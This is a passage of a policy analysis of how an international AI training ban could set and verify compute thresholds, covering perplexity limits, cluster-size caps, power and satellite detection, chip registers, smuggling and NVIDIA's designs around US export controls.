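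This measurement is attractive for a ban because it automatically reflects better pre-training algorithms. It also takes little compute. Testing a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, or an hour and a half on one H100 at 40% utilization. A monitor with access to saved versions of the model could repeat the test during training and stop the run partway through, which isn't possible with a measure that depends on post-training.

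Companies divide text into tokens differently, and *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, warns that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing its model's token vocabulary. Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 1,920. One splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.92 and its perplexity is 6.8. The other splits it into 800 tokens, so its loss per token is 2.4 and its perplexity is 11. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, as long as everyone uses the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily produce a shared test set.

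Kaplan's objections are harder to fix. One of the three reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) is that the measure misses reinforcement learning, which produced the large gap between GPT-4o and o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set in 2023 a little below GPT-4's loss would have left nearly all the progress of those years legal, including the first reasoning models. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on.

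Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap. It compares reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among those with the same base perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best score among all the reasoning models compared (range 35% to 75%). If leading private models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies barred from improving pre-training would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

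Kaplan thinks companies under a cap would turn to reinforcement learning, which could make models more dangerous. Anthropic trains with thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's post for the point that companies could use the time under a cap to look for better ways to train.

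The remaining objection is that companies could easily worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. This matters most for an automatic trigger. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z could still be very capable, but the logarithm in the loss would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing a Z. Anyone would notice this trick, but a developer who needed the model to look only half a percent worse could find a much subtler one.

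### Who could observe it, and who could game it?

A monitor needs the model itself to measure effective compute or perplexity. Heim and Koessler conclude that outsiders would need more proprietary information to verify effective compute than to verify training compute, and that publishing effective compute could reveal a company's algorithmic progress to rivals. Pachocki acknowledges a similar drawback for OpenAI's perplexity figures. Under a ban, often only the company or government being inspected could calculate the number, and it would have a strong incentive to understate it.

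A developer can make the model do badly on purpose even if the test questions are secret. Auditors would have to read the training code and data and perhaps train the model a little further, as Larsen and colleagues suggest, to see whether hidden abilities come back. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company might have a good technical reason for a choice that could also affect perplexity, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once.

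Heim and Koessler find no agreement on which performance measure effective compute should use, or on whether to measure it before or after post-training. They hope researchers might one day build a measure for AI similar to GDP per capita, based on a standard basket of benchmarks. For now, they recommend against using effective compute in regulation.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, because it would slow companies down and because a weak standard can be improved. They want a neutral third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for. Their position is reasonable for a voluntary agreement among companies that currently face no limit, but much less convincing for a trigger that has to work the first time. Perplexity would be more useful as a second check inside a monitored run, where a surprisingly low loss would be a good reason to pause.

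### Cutting the threshold on a schedule

A treaty could schedule future cuts to the threshold in its text, so that no one has to measure performance. If the threshold fell by a factor of three each year, a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would drop to $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ after one year and $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ after two. The monitor would need to know only the date and the total training compute, and no developer could delay a cut by hiding its progress.

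The negotiators have to choose the rate in advance, though, and a mistake compounds. After four years, a schedule that assumes threefold annual progress allows 16 times as much compute as one that assumes sixfold. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress at the average rate. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Part of that growth came from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, but a schedule based on the earlier trend would probably have lowered the threshold too slowly.

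A schedule could also lower the threshold too fast. If the ban works, researchers will have less compute for experiments, so algorithms should improve more slowly. The threshold would still fall on schedule, forbidding models that were no more dangerous than before.

Heim and Koessler would let regulators decide how quickly to adjust a threshold, and suggest reviewing it at least every couple of months. They think it needs to fall no faster than algorithms become more efficient, since society may also get better at handling a given capability. They criticize the EU's AI Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to change the threshold. Cheaper chips let more people reach the threshold, but they don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

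The agency proposed by Scher and colleagues could gather evidence for threshold reviews by testing the medium-sized models it monitors. If models trained with $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP start to match last year's best models trained with $9 \times 10^{23}$, the agency knows that efficiency has tripled. It would still miss any improvements that secret projects had discovered.

The agency can also start with a margin. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about tenfold to allow for future improvements in post-training. At an improvement rate of threefold to sixfold a year, a tenfold margin lasts 1.3 to 2.1 years.

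### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Another option is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tested this idea for ordinary regulation. They projected that the compute used for AI worldwide would grow about fourfold a year, and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They expected between 103 and 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above $10^{26}$. A relative threshold would keep the number manageable, since in their median forecast only 14 to 16 models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run.

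Like Hooker's percentile, a threshold set relative to the largest training run suits a busy agency, but it moves in the wrong direction for a ban because it rises as runs grow. If the largest run grows fourfold a year while algorithms become three times more efficient, the effective compute allowed below the threshold grows twelvefold a year.

A successful ban would also freeze any threshold defined relative to the largest training run, because nobody would train a larger model. Better algorithms would then weaken it as they weaken any fixed threshold. An illegal run that set a new record would raise the threshold. If the monitor discovered that somebody had secretly trained a model with $10^{27}$ FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of the record would rise to $10^{26}$ FLOP.

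Counting only the past year's runs creates the opposite problem, because the threshold falls too fast. If the largest run is $10^{26}$ FLOP, the new threshold is $10^{25}$. The largest legal run the next year is then just under $10^{25}$, so the threshold drops to $10^{24}$, and it keeps falling tenfold a year until it forbids practically all training. Nobody would deliberately choose that rate of decline. The rule could instead count only runs from before the ban, but that would be a fixed threshold with a more complicated definition.

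### Limiting the algorithms themselves

If algorithms stopped becoming more efficient, a fixed compute threshold would keep corresponding to the same level of capability, and nobody would need to calculate a multiplier. Scher and colleagues try to achieve this by limiting research and listing permitted techniques.

The list applies only above $10^{22}$ FLOP, but the draft defines methods broadly to include architectures, tokenizers, optimizers (the procedures that adjust the parameters), data selection and generation, and reinforcement learning algorithms. The agency can approve small changes to a run in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the list to cover algorithms that existed before the agreement. A newer method in someone's code would then both break the rules and be evidence of forbidden research.

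The list doesn't cover prompting and other ways of getting more out of a finished model, because those don't change the parameters. Developers might also find better settings or better data while using only approved methods. The institute calls this a gamble, because the ban relies on $10^{24}$ FLOP being too little for superintelligence with the old algorithms, and on $10^{22}$ FLOP being too little even with any algorithms people discover illegally.

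The research limits are meant to improve those odds. Scher and colleagues support them because ordinary progress would make ever smaller clusters dangerous, a sudden breakthrough could do the same with little warning, and an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

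Larsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. If companies may keep improving algorithms but not use them, the unused progress builds up. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, five years of unused progress would let a single $10^{24}$ FLOP run produce what would have taken $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at the start. A thief or a government that left the treaty could exploit that progress immediately. Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, and that the delay may still be worth it. They would favour a perplexity limit much more if it came with a limit on algorithmic progress.

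One objection to restricting research is that governments would be policing ideas. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are controversial and "normally a bad idea". Compliance would also be hard to verify, since a new training method may fit on a page and researchers can test many ideas on a few chips. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest some protection, because the most valuable innovations may show their full benefit only at a scale that the ban forbids. But this protection is limited, because a secret project could run small experiments and extrapolate from them, as Gundlach and colleagues did to find the transformer's growing advantage.

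The list also doesn't work as an automatic trigger, because someone has to decide whether a piece of code is an approved method, a harmless variation or something new. An agency could reduce the need for judgment by approving exact versions of training software, which a computer can check, but developers would then need permission for every bug fix.

The agency would still need a numerical threshold alongside the list, and would sometimes have to cut it suddenly. If inspectors discovered a new technique as valuable as the transformer, the strict line would have to drop from $10^{24}$ to about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to keep the same meaning. The agency's head could make this cut under the thirty-day emergency power, but only the United States and China together could make it last.

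## What does a limit on cluster size catch?

The same emergency power lets the agency's head change how large a cluster people may keep without monitoring. Both limits are necessary, because a ban on large training runs has little effect if anyone can own an unmonitored cluster that can finish one in a week.

A limit on cluster size, or speed cap, restricts peak speed in FLOP/s. By the hardware formula, it also limits total compute if developers won't let a run last longer than some time $L$:

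$$C_{\max} = S \cdot U \cdot L$$

where $S$ is the largest legal speed and $U$ the utilization. The two-year estimate that Scher and colleagues give for their limit of 16 H100-equivalents assumes 8-bit arithmetic, in which one H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilization, such a cluster works at

$$16 \times 1{,}979 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \approx 1.58 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

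At that speed it reaches the monitored threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in 7.3 days, so the owner could easily exceed that threshold in secret. Reaching the strict threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes two years.

### The longest run worth starting

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that waiting stops paying off after a certain time. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a deadline $T$. Starting early leaves more time to train, but starting late allows the developer to buy better chips. If the speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at rate $g$, a run that starts at time $s$ gets compute in proportion to

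$$e^{g s}\,(T - s)$$

which is largest when the run lasts $T - s = 1/g$. A developer who trains for longer than that will lose to a rival who started later. With the growth rate that Sevilla and colleagues used for hardware, 0.28 a year, the limit is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to start late, and including them cuts the limit to 1.2 years. Growing budgets cut it further, to 6.5 months.

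Epoch AI has since updated the estimate for hardware and algorithms together to 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14. Frontier runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around 2027.

But developers don't seem to reason this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a student project from 2023, checked the model against 95 training runs. On average, developers used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years, and few seem to have delayed a run to get better ones. Still, no run lasted more than six months, so most of the limits held even though the explanation for them looked wrong. Sevilla replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of releasing late, but still expected a limit of roughly a year to hold, at least while hardware and algorithms kept improving at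 recent rates.

Under a successful ban they wouldn't. As growth slows, $1/g$ gets larger, and with no growth at all there is no limit. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the effect of a treaty that slows progress to 6% a year in hardware, 50% in algorithms and 3% in spending:

$$\frac{1}{\ln 1.06 + \ln 1.5 + \ln 1.03} \approx 2.03\ \text{years} \approx 740\ \text{days}$$

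At today's growth rates, the same formula gives about four and a half months. Sixteen H100s reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 730 days, so by Rahman's figures the 16-chip limit has almost no safety margin.

The more a ban slows progress, the longer a training run is worth continuing, and the more computation a cluster within the size limit can do. If algorithms improved by only 10% a year, with no progress in chips or budgets, a run of more than ten years would be worth starting. Sixteen H100s would do about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in that time, as much as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. Restricting research still helps the monitor overall, because threefold annual progress in algorithms would make the same cluster nine times as effective after only two years.

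Rahman points out that a longer secret run also gives whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to expose it, although a shorter run needs more hardware and is more conspicuous. If the chance of discovery is 5% a month, a three-month run escapes detection 86% of the time and a two-year run 29%. Hardware failures are a much smaller obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, hardware failed about once per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a 16-chip cluster would have five or six failures in two years.

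### Why sixteen chips?

Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly because it matches the training thresholds and partly because it affects few private citizens, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. They didn't go lower partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They think governments could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

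Sixteen is well below that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes in its explanation of the thresholds that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but it hopes that somebody would notice a run lasting two years. Scher and colleagues nevertheless say the limit might have to drop to eight.

Owning a cluster above the limit would remain legal under their draft, but the chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Big data centers could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips to a big data center and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Scher and colleagues also consider doing this in stages, beginning with sites of more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days, but owners covered in later stages would have more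 time to hide their chips.

The limit can also look far too low. The largest known training runs used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. In 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to perform that much computation. Under a limit of 64 H100s, matching such a run would still take about 50 years, even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

But this assumes that only a model well beyond today's frontier would be dangerous. The institute's strict threshold is 500 times lower than the compute used in those runs, partly because the institute thinks current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. With 8-bit arithmetic, 64 H100s would reach that threshold in six months, and developers have already completed runs at least that long. The tenfold allowance for better algorithms could also run out in about two years. The higher limit makes sense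 only for someone who thinks today's models are safe and trusts the research ban to hold.

As chips improve, a limit on cluster size catches clusters with fewer chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that one server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips counts as about 18 H100-equivalents, so a single server now exceeds the limit. Falling prices would also let far more people afford to exceed it. If computing speed per dollar kept growing by 37% a year, which is Rahman's figure for today, capacity that cost $500,000 would cost about $100,000 after five years. At the 6% that Rahman assumes under a treaty, it would still cost about $370,000.

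### Experiments and inference

A speed cap avoids most disputes about what counts toward a training total. It applies to peak speed, so the monitor doesn't have to measure utilization. It also applies whether the developer calls a job training, data generation or a failed experiment.

A cap on cluster size also limits the research behind a model, which Kaplan says requires a lot of compute. Sixteen H100s could run about 50 experiments of $10^{22}$ FLOP in a year. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could run more than 300,000 without any of them exceeding a limit on individual training runs.

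A limit on cluster size restricts inference in the same way. One attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack could take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s could make about 27 attempts a day, and 100,000 H100s could make about 170,000. A low limit wouldn't stop a criminal who had a copy of the model, but it would greatly reduce the scale of the attack.

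A limit on cluster size gives less protection as inference becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. At those rates, a cluster of constant size could run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

The main weakness of a speed cap is that it doesn't measure what the chips are doing. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page, a Google site in Nebraska holds an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents. If the site counts as one cluster, it has about twice the speed that Aguirre would allow and about twenty times what Miotti would, so it would be illegal under both proposals even if Google used it only to answer customers' questions. Outsiders often can't find out what a site is used for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*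 quotes Epoch AI as warning that even a perfect analysis may leave Epoch "in the dark about who uses it".

A high, strict cap is simple to enforce, but it also forbids useful work. A low cap like that of Scher and colleagues interferes less with such work because it only brings chips under monitoring, but inspectors then have to work out what those chips are doing. Automatic enforcement would suit an undeclared cluster above the cap, since it breaks the rules whatever its purpose.

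A limit on cluster size also requires a rule for which chips count as one cluster. Under the draft treaty, this depends on whether the chips share a site or work together, with further tests for connection speed and memory.

### What can a monitor see from outside?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the signs that would reveal sites of different sizes. The table adds to their comparison a 16-chip cluster and the time each size would need to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization.

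| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Hard to hide, even on purpose | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-meter shipping container | 117 days |
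| 16 | 16–26 kW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

Cooling equipment is the best clue that a building houses a large cluster. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. A site with 100 H100-equivalents wouldn't show this clue, but it could still break the strict threshold in four months.

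The claim that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one open study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. In the test sample, it identified every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest size a monitor could find.

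Four misses are very little evidence, because a classifier that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. A search would also need very few false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, inspectors would have 5,900 extra sites to visit.

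Finding data centers across a whole country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits and company documents, warns in the 404 Media article that it may never hear of some sites below 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report that its catalog covers sites with 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although Epoch was looking only for large sites. Scher and Thiergart write that satellite images probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Infrared images can help show whether a data center is in use, because constantly running chips may keep it within a narrow temperature range all day.

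All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It would need about 150 MW, which undersea cables can easily deliver, and seawater would cool it well. The main difficulty is repairs. Meta's Llama 3.1 run on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours, and technicians have to fix many network faults by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely build underground or disguise the site as an ordinary factory.

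Aguirre's strict cap, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s, is therefore high enough for satellites to help enforce it. Miotti's cap, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, is near the limit of what the one study supports. For the 16-chip threshold, monitors would have to rely on informants, sales records and electricity data.

### Electric power as a metric

A government could also set the limit in megawatts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using energy data to find unauthorized data centers, since energy use is directly related to the amount of computation. Utilities already measure electricity for billing, so a monitor wouldn't depend on the developer's own figures.

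Parshall estimates that an H100 server uses about 1 kW per chip in practice and that cooling adds 60%. Sixteen chips would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. That load would be conspicuous in a home, so a hidden cluster would more likely be in a business. About 943,000 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kW.

The daily pattern of power use narrows these down, because a training cluster runs around the clock, while most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six stayed close to their peak load in a typical month. A 16-chip cluster with its own meter would fall below that 50 kW cut-off, so the sample is only indirect evidence about the smallest clusters.

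Utilities have found loads like this before. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, British Columbia's electricity company, searched for cannabis growers who were stealing an estimated 20 to 40 kW of power per site. The company compared the power it sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded, which helped cut the theft by more than 80%.

Koopmanschap and Barten are much less optimistic. They argue that even a 100 kW load has no distinctive signature, because cold stores, telephone exchanges and other businesses also run day and night. The disagreement is largely about what data the monitor has. Parshall assumes trustworthy readings from meters and power lines, and inspectors who can follow them up. That is reasonable when a government is looking for private offenders in its own country, but a government with a secret project could falsify the readings. Parshall's estimates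 also leave out sites that generate their own power.

A developer could also hide a cluster by powering it through a larger business's electricity meter. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip cluster. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would need about 130 such clusters to finish within two years. Inspectors would need to visit fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen hosts a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster before the run ended. The US workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year.

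The odds are far worse at the strict threshold of Scher and colleagues. A single 16-chip cluster can reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in two years, and for a 95% chance of finding one cluster among 235,000 hosts, inspectors would have to visit

$$\frac{0.95 \times 235{,}000}{2} \approx 112{,}000$$

of them each year. Random inspections therefore work well against the huge runs that need many hidden clusters, but not against the smallest run that the treaty forbids.

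Power is also a less direct measure of danger than computing speed, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW to 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028. That is 2.7 times as much computing capacity per megawatt, so a fixed power limit would permit a cluster 2.7 times as fast after two years. But power readings can help distinguish training from inference, as with Kimpson and colleagues' simulated meter.

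A utility could enforce a power limit by disconnecting the site. But large hospitals and refrigerated warehouses also draw steady power all day, and cutting them off by mistake could kill people or spoil food. If a reading is unusual, an inspector should visit the building before anyone cuts the supply.

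## Can a monitor count chips instead?

Small clusters are hard to find once they are running, but a handful of factories make all their chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore argue that a monitor should put tracking chips ahead of searching for data centers. A government that already has the chips could probably hide them in groups of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Inspecting every medium-sized data center would also waste a lot of effort, because AI used less than a fifth of data centers' power as of 2024, and some of the other sites run secret government networks.

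They would still watch for new data centers, which they think might be enough within one country, where the offenders are private companies. They expect chip tracking to be more reliable between governments.

### From the factory to the register

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in AI chips and also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run.

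A monitor could therefore count the same chips at several stages. An H100 contains five working stacks of memory, so five million stacks should make a million H100s. If a packaging plant received that many stacks and shipped only 900,000 chips, it would have to explain where the other 500,000 stacks went.

Under the draft treaty, each government submits a register listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in its covered clusters. The government updates it every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, since an owner could otherwise report a working chip as broken and keep it. If inspectors can't track a factory's output, the factory has to stop making AI chips. The United States and China must both approve any sale of chipmaking equipment, because a factory can supply a country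 with chips for many years after the country leaves the treaty, while AI chips typically last only a few years.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that tracking chips, unlike searching for clusters, works about as well for a low compute threshold as for a high one, because inspectors follow each chip individually. A low threshold does make it easier to steal enough chips in transit. It could also eventually make secret factories practical, because a violator would need fewer or simpler chips, but a factory would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

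### China's own chips

China is building a separate supply chain. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, has its processors made in China without ASML's most advanced machines. By the end of 2025, Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA, at least on paper, as the country's main source of new AI computing power.

Chinese chip output is still small. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 NVIDIA B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. The main constraint seems to be a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese memory makers are working to fix.

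However, the absolute number of chips matters for a ban. A B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so even the low estimate comes to about 155,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is enough for more than 9,000 clusters of 16. Combined in one cluster, they could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in under two hours, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization.

A monitor that watched only the companies named above would miss these chips. The draft treaty avoids the problem by making China a founding member, which opens Chinese factories to inspection. The narrow supply chain makes counting much easier, but counting still requires China's participation.

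### How many chips are accounted for?

Factory tracking covers only new chips, so a monitor also has to find the ones already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI data, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them, though these figures appear to be H100-equivalents rather than chip counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025.

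Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers that Epoch AI doesn't list separately, and 3.4 million to other owners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the "other" group is mostly smaller cloud companies, many working on projects backed by their governments. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

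A million H100-equivalents would be hard to hide in one place because they would need over 1,000 MW of power. But a ban also has to cover small clusters. To rule out a single undeclared cluster of 16, a monitor would have to account for all but about one in every 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

Even the 15.7 million haven't been traced the way an inspector would want. Epoch AI estimates ownership mostly from financial reports and analysts' figures. For example, it infers that Microsoft accounts for about 21% of NVIDIA's data center revenue and assigns it a similar share of the chips. Its estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap larger than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten consider missing. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about a million more that it had counted twice, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The estimates also leave out unsold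 stock, which was worth $21 billion at NVIDIA alone at the end of 2025.

This is good enough for comparing companies but far too rough for finding hidden clusters. Governments could get a much more accurate count by demanding the sellers' records and checking serial numbers. They would also have to hurry, because the total is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

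### Smuggled chips

Sellers' records show the first buyer, who may not be the final one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Investigators can look for this in customs data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch doesn't show where the servers went, but a monitor with access to both countries' records could use it to decide where to start investigating.

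Another check is to estimate how much computing power a country's AI industry needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents this way, while a colleague who counted chips plus rented foreign capacity got 2.7 million. The author concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Two national totals can also agree even if a few hundred chips are missing.

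Smuggling on this scale happened without an international register and without help from the importing country. A treaty that included China would provide both, so the smuggling is weaker evidence against relying on chip counts than it seems. The chips already smuggled would remain a problem, because their owners may not want to declare them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments offer to buy these chips, or subsidize electricity for owners who move them to a monitored site.

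### What is an AI chip?

A register also needs a rule for which chips to include. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and they leave the precise definition to an annex. Today's AI chips are distinctive for their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks, but gaming and phone chips also have such circuits.

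The draft treaty measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

$M$ is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions, and $b$ is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. An H100 can do 494.5 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers:

$$2 \times 494.5 \times 16 = 15{,}824$$

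The chip does twice as many steps on 8-bit numbers, but each step has half the bit length, so the TPP stays the same. The formula ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

TPP is easy to add up. The draft's limit of 16 H100s is a total TPP of 253,184, whatever the mix of chips. But the total depends on which chips are counted. A recent phone can do about 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 280. An office with 905 such phones would exceed the limit, so the treaty needs some way to exclude them.

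Even the H100-equivalent varies with the number format used to compare chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page uses 8-bit speed, while the draft treaty uses 16-bit speed or TPP. A chip that is no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic counts for half as much in Epoch AI's figures as under the treaty. Newer chips add 4-bit formats, which can make a larger difference. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether NVIDIA's newest chips are counted by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

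### How NVIDIA designed around the export limits

American export controls are the best available test of what happens when a government restricts some chips but not others. In October 2022 the United States began to require a license to sell a chip to China if its speed multiplied by bit length (essentially its TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

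NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. About a month later the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did AI arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | License for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
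| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but the chip was still legal because a chip had to meet both conditions before it needed a license. Engineers could work around its slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Scher and colleagues estimate that this run used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times their strict threshold.

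In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connection speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. For the H100 that is

$$\frac{15{,}824}{814} \approx 19.4$$

Without this limit, a company could have sold smaller chips and let customers combine them. A chip a quarter the size of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,956, under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The new rule required a license for any data center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. It also set limits for chips in between, including one at a TPP of 2,400.

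NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It did arithmetic far more slowly than an H100 but had more and faster memory, which made it good at running finished models. In December 2024 officials also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory by itself, and in April 2025 they told NVIDIA that it needed a license for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. A few months later the government allowed H20 sales again.

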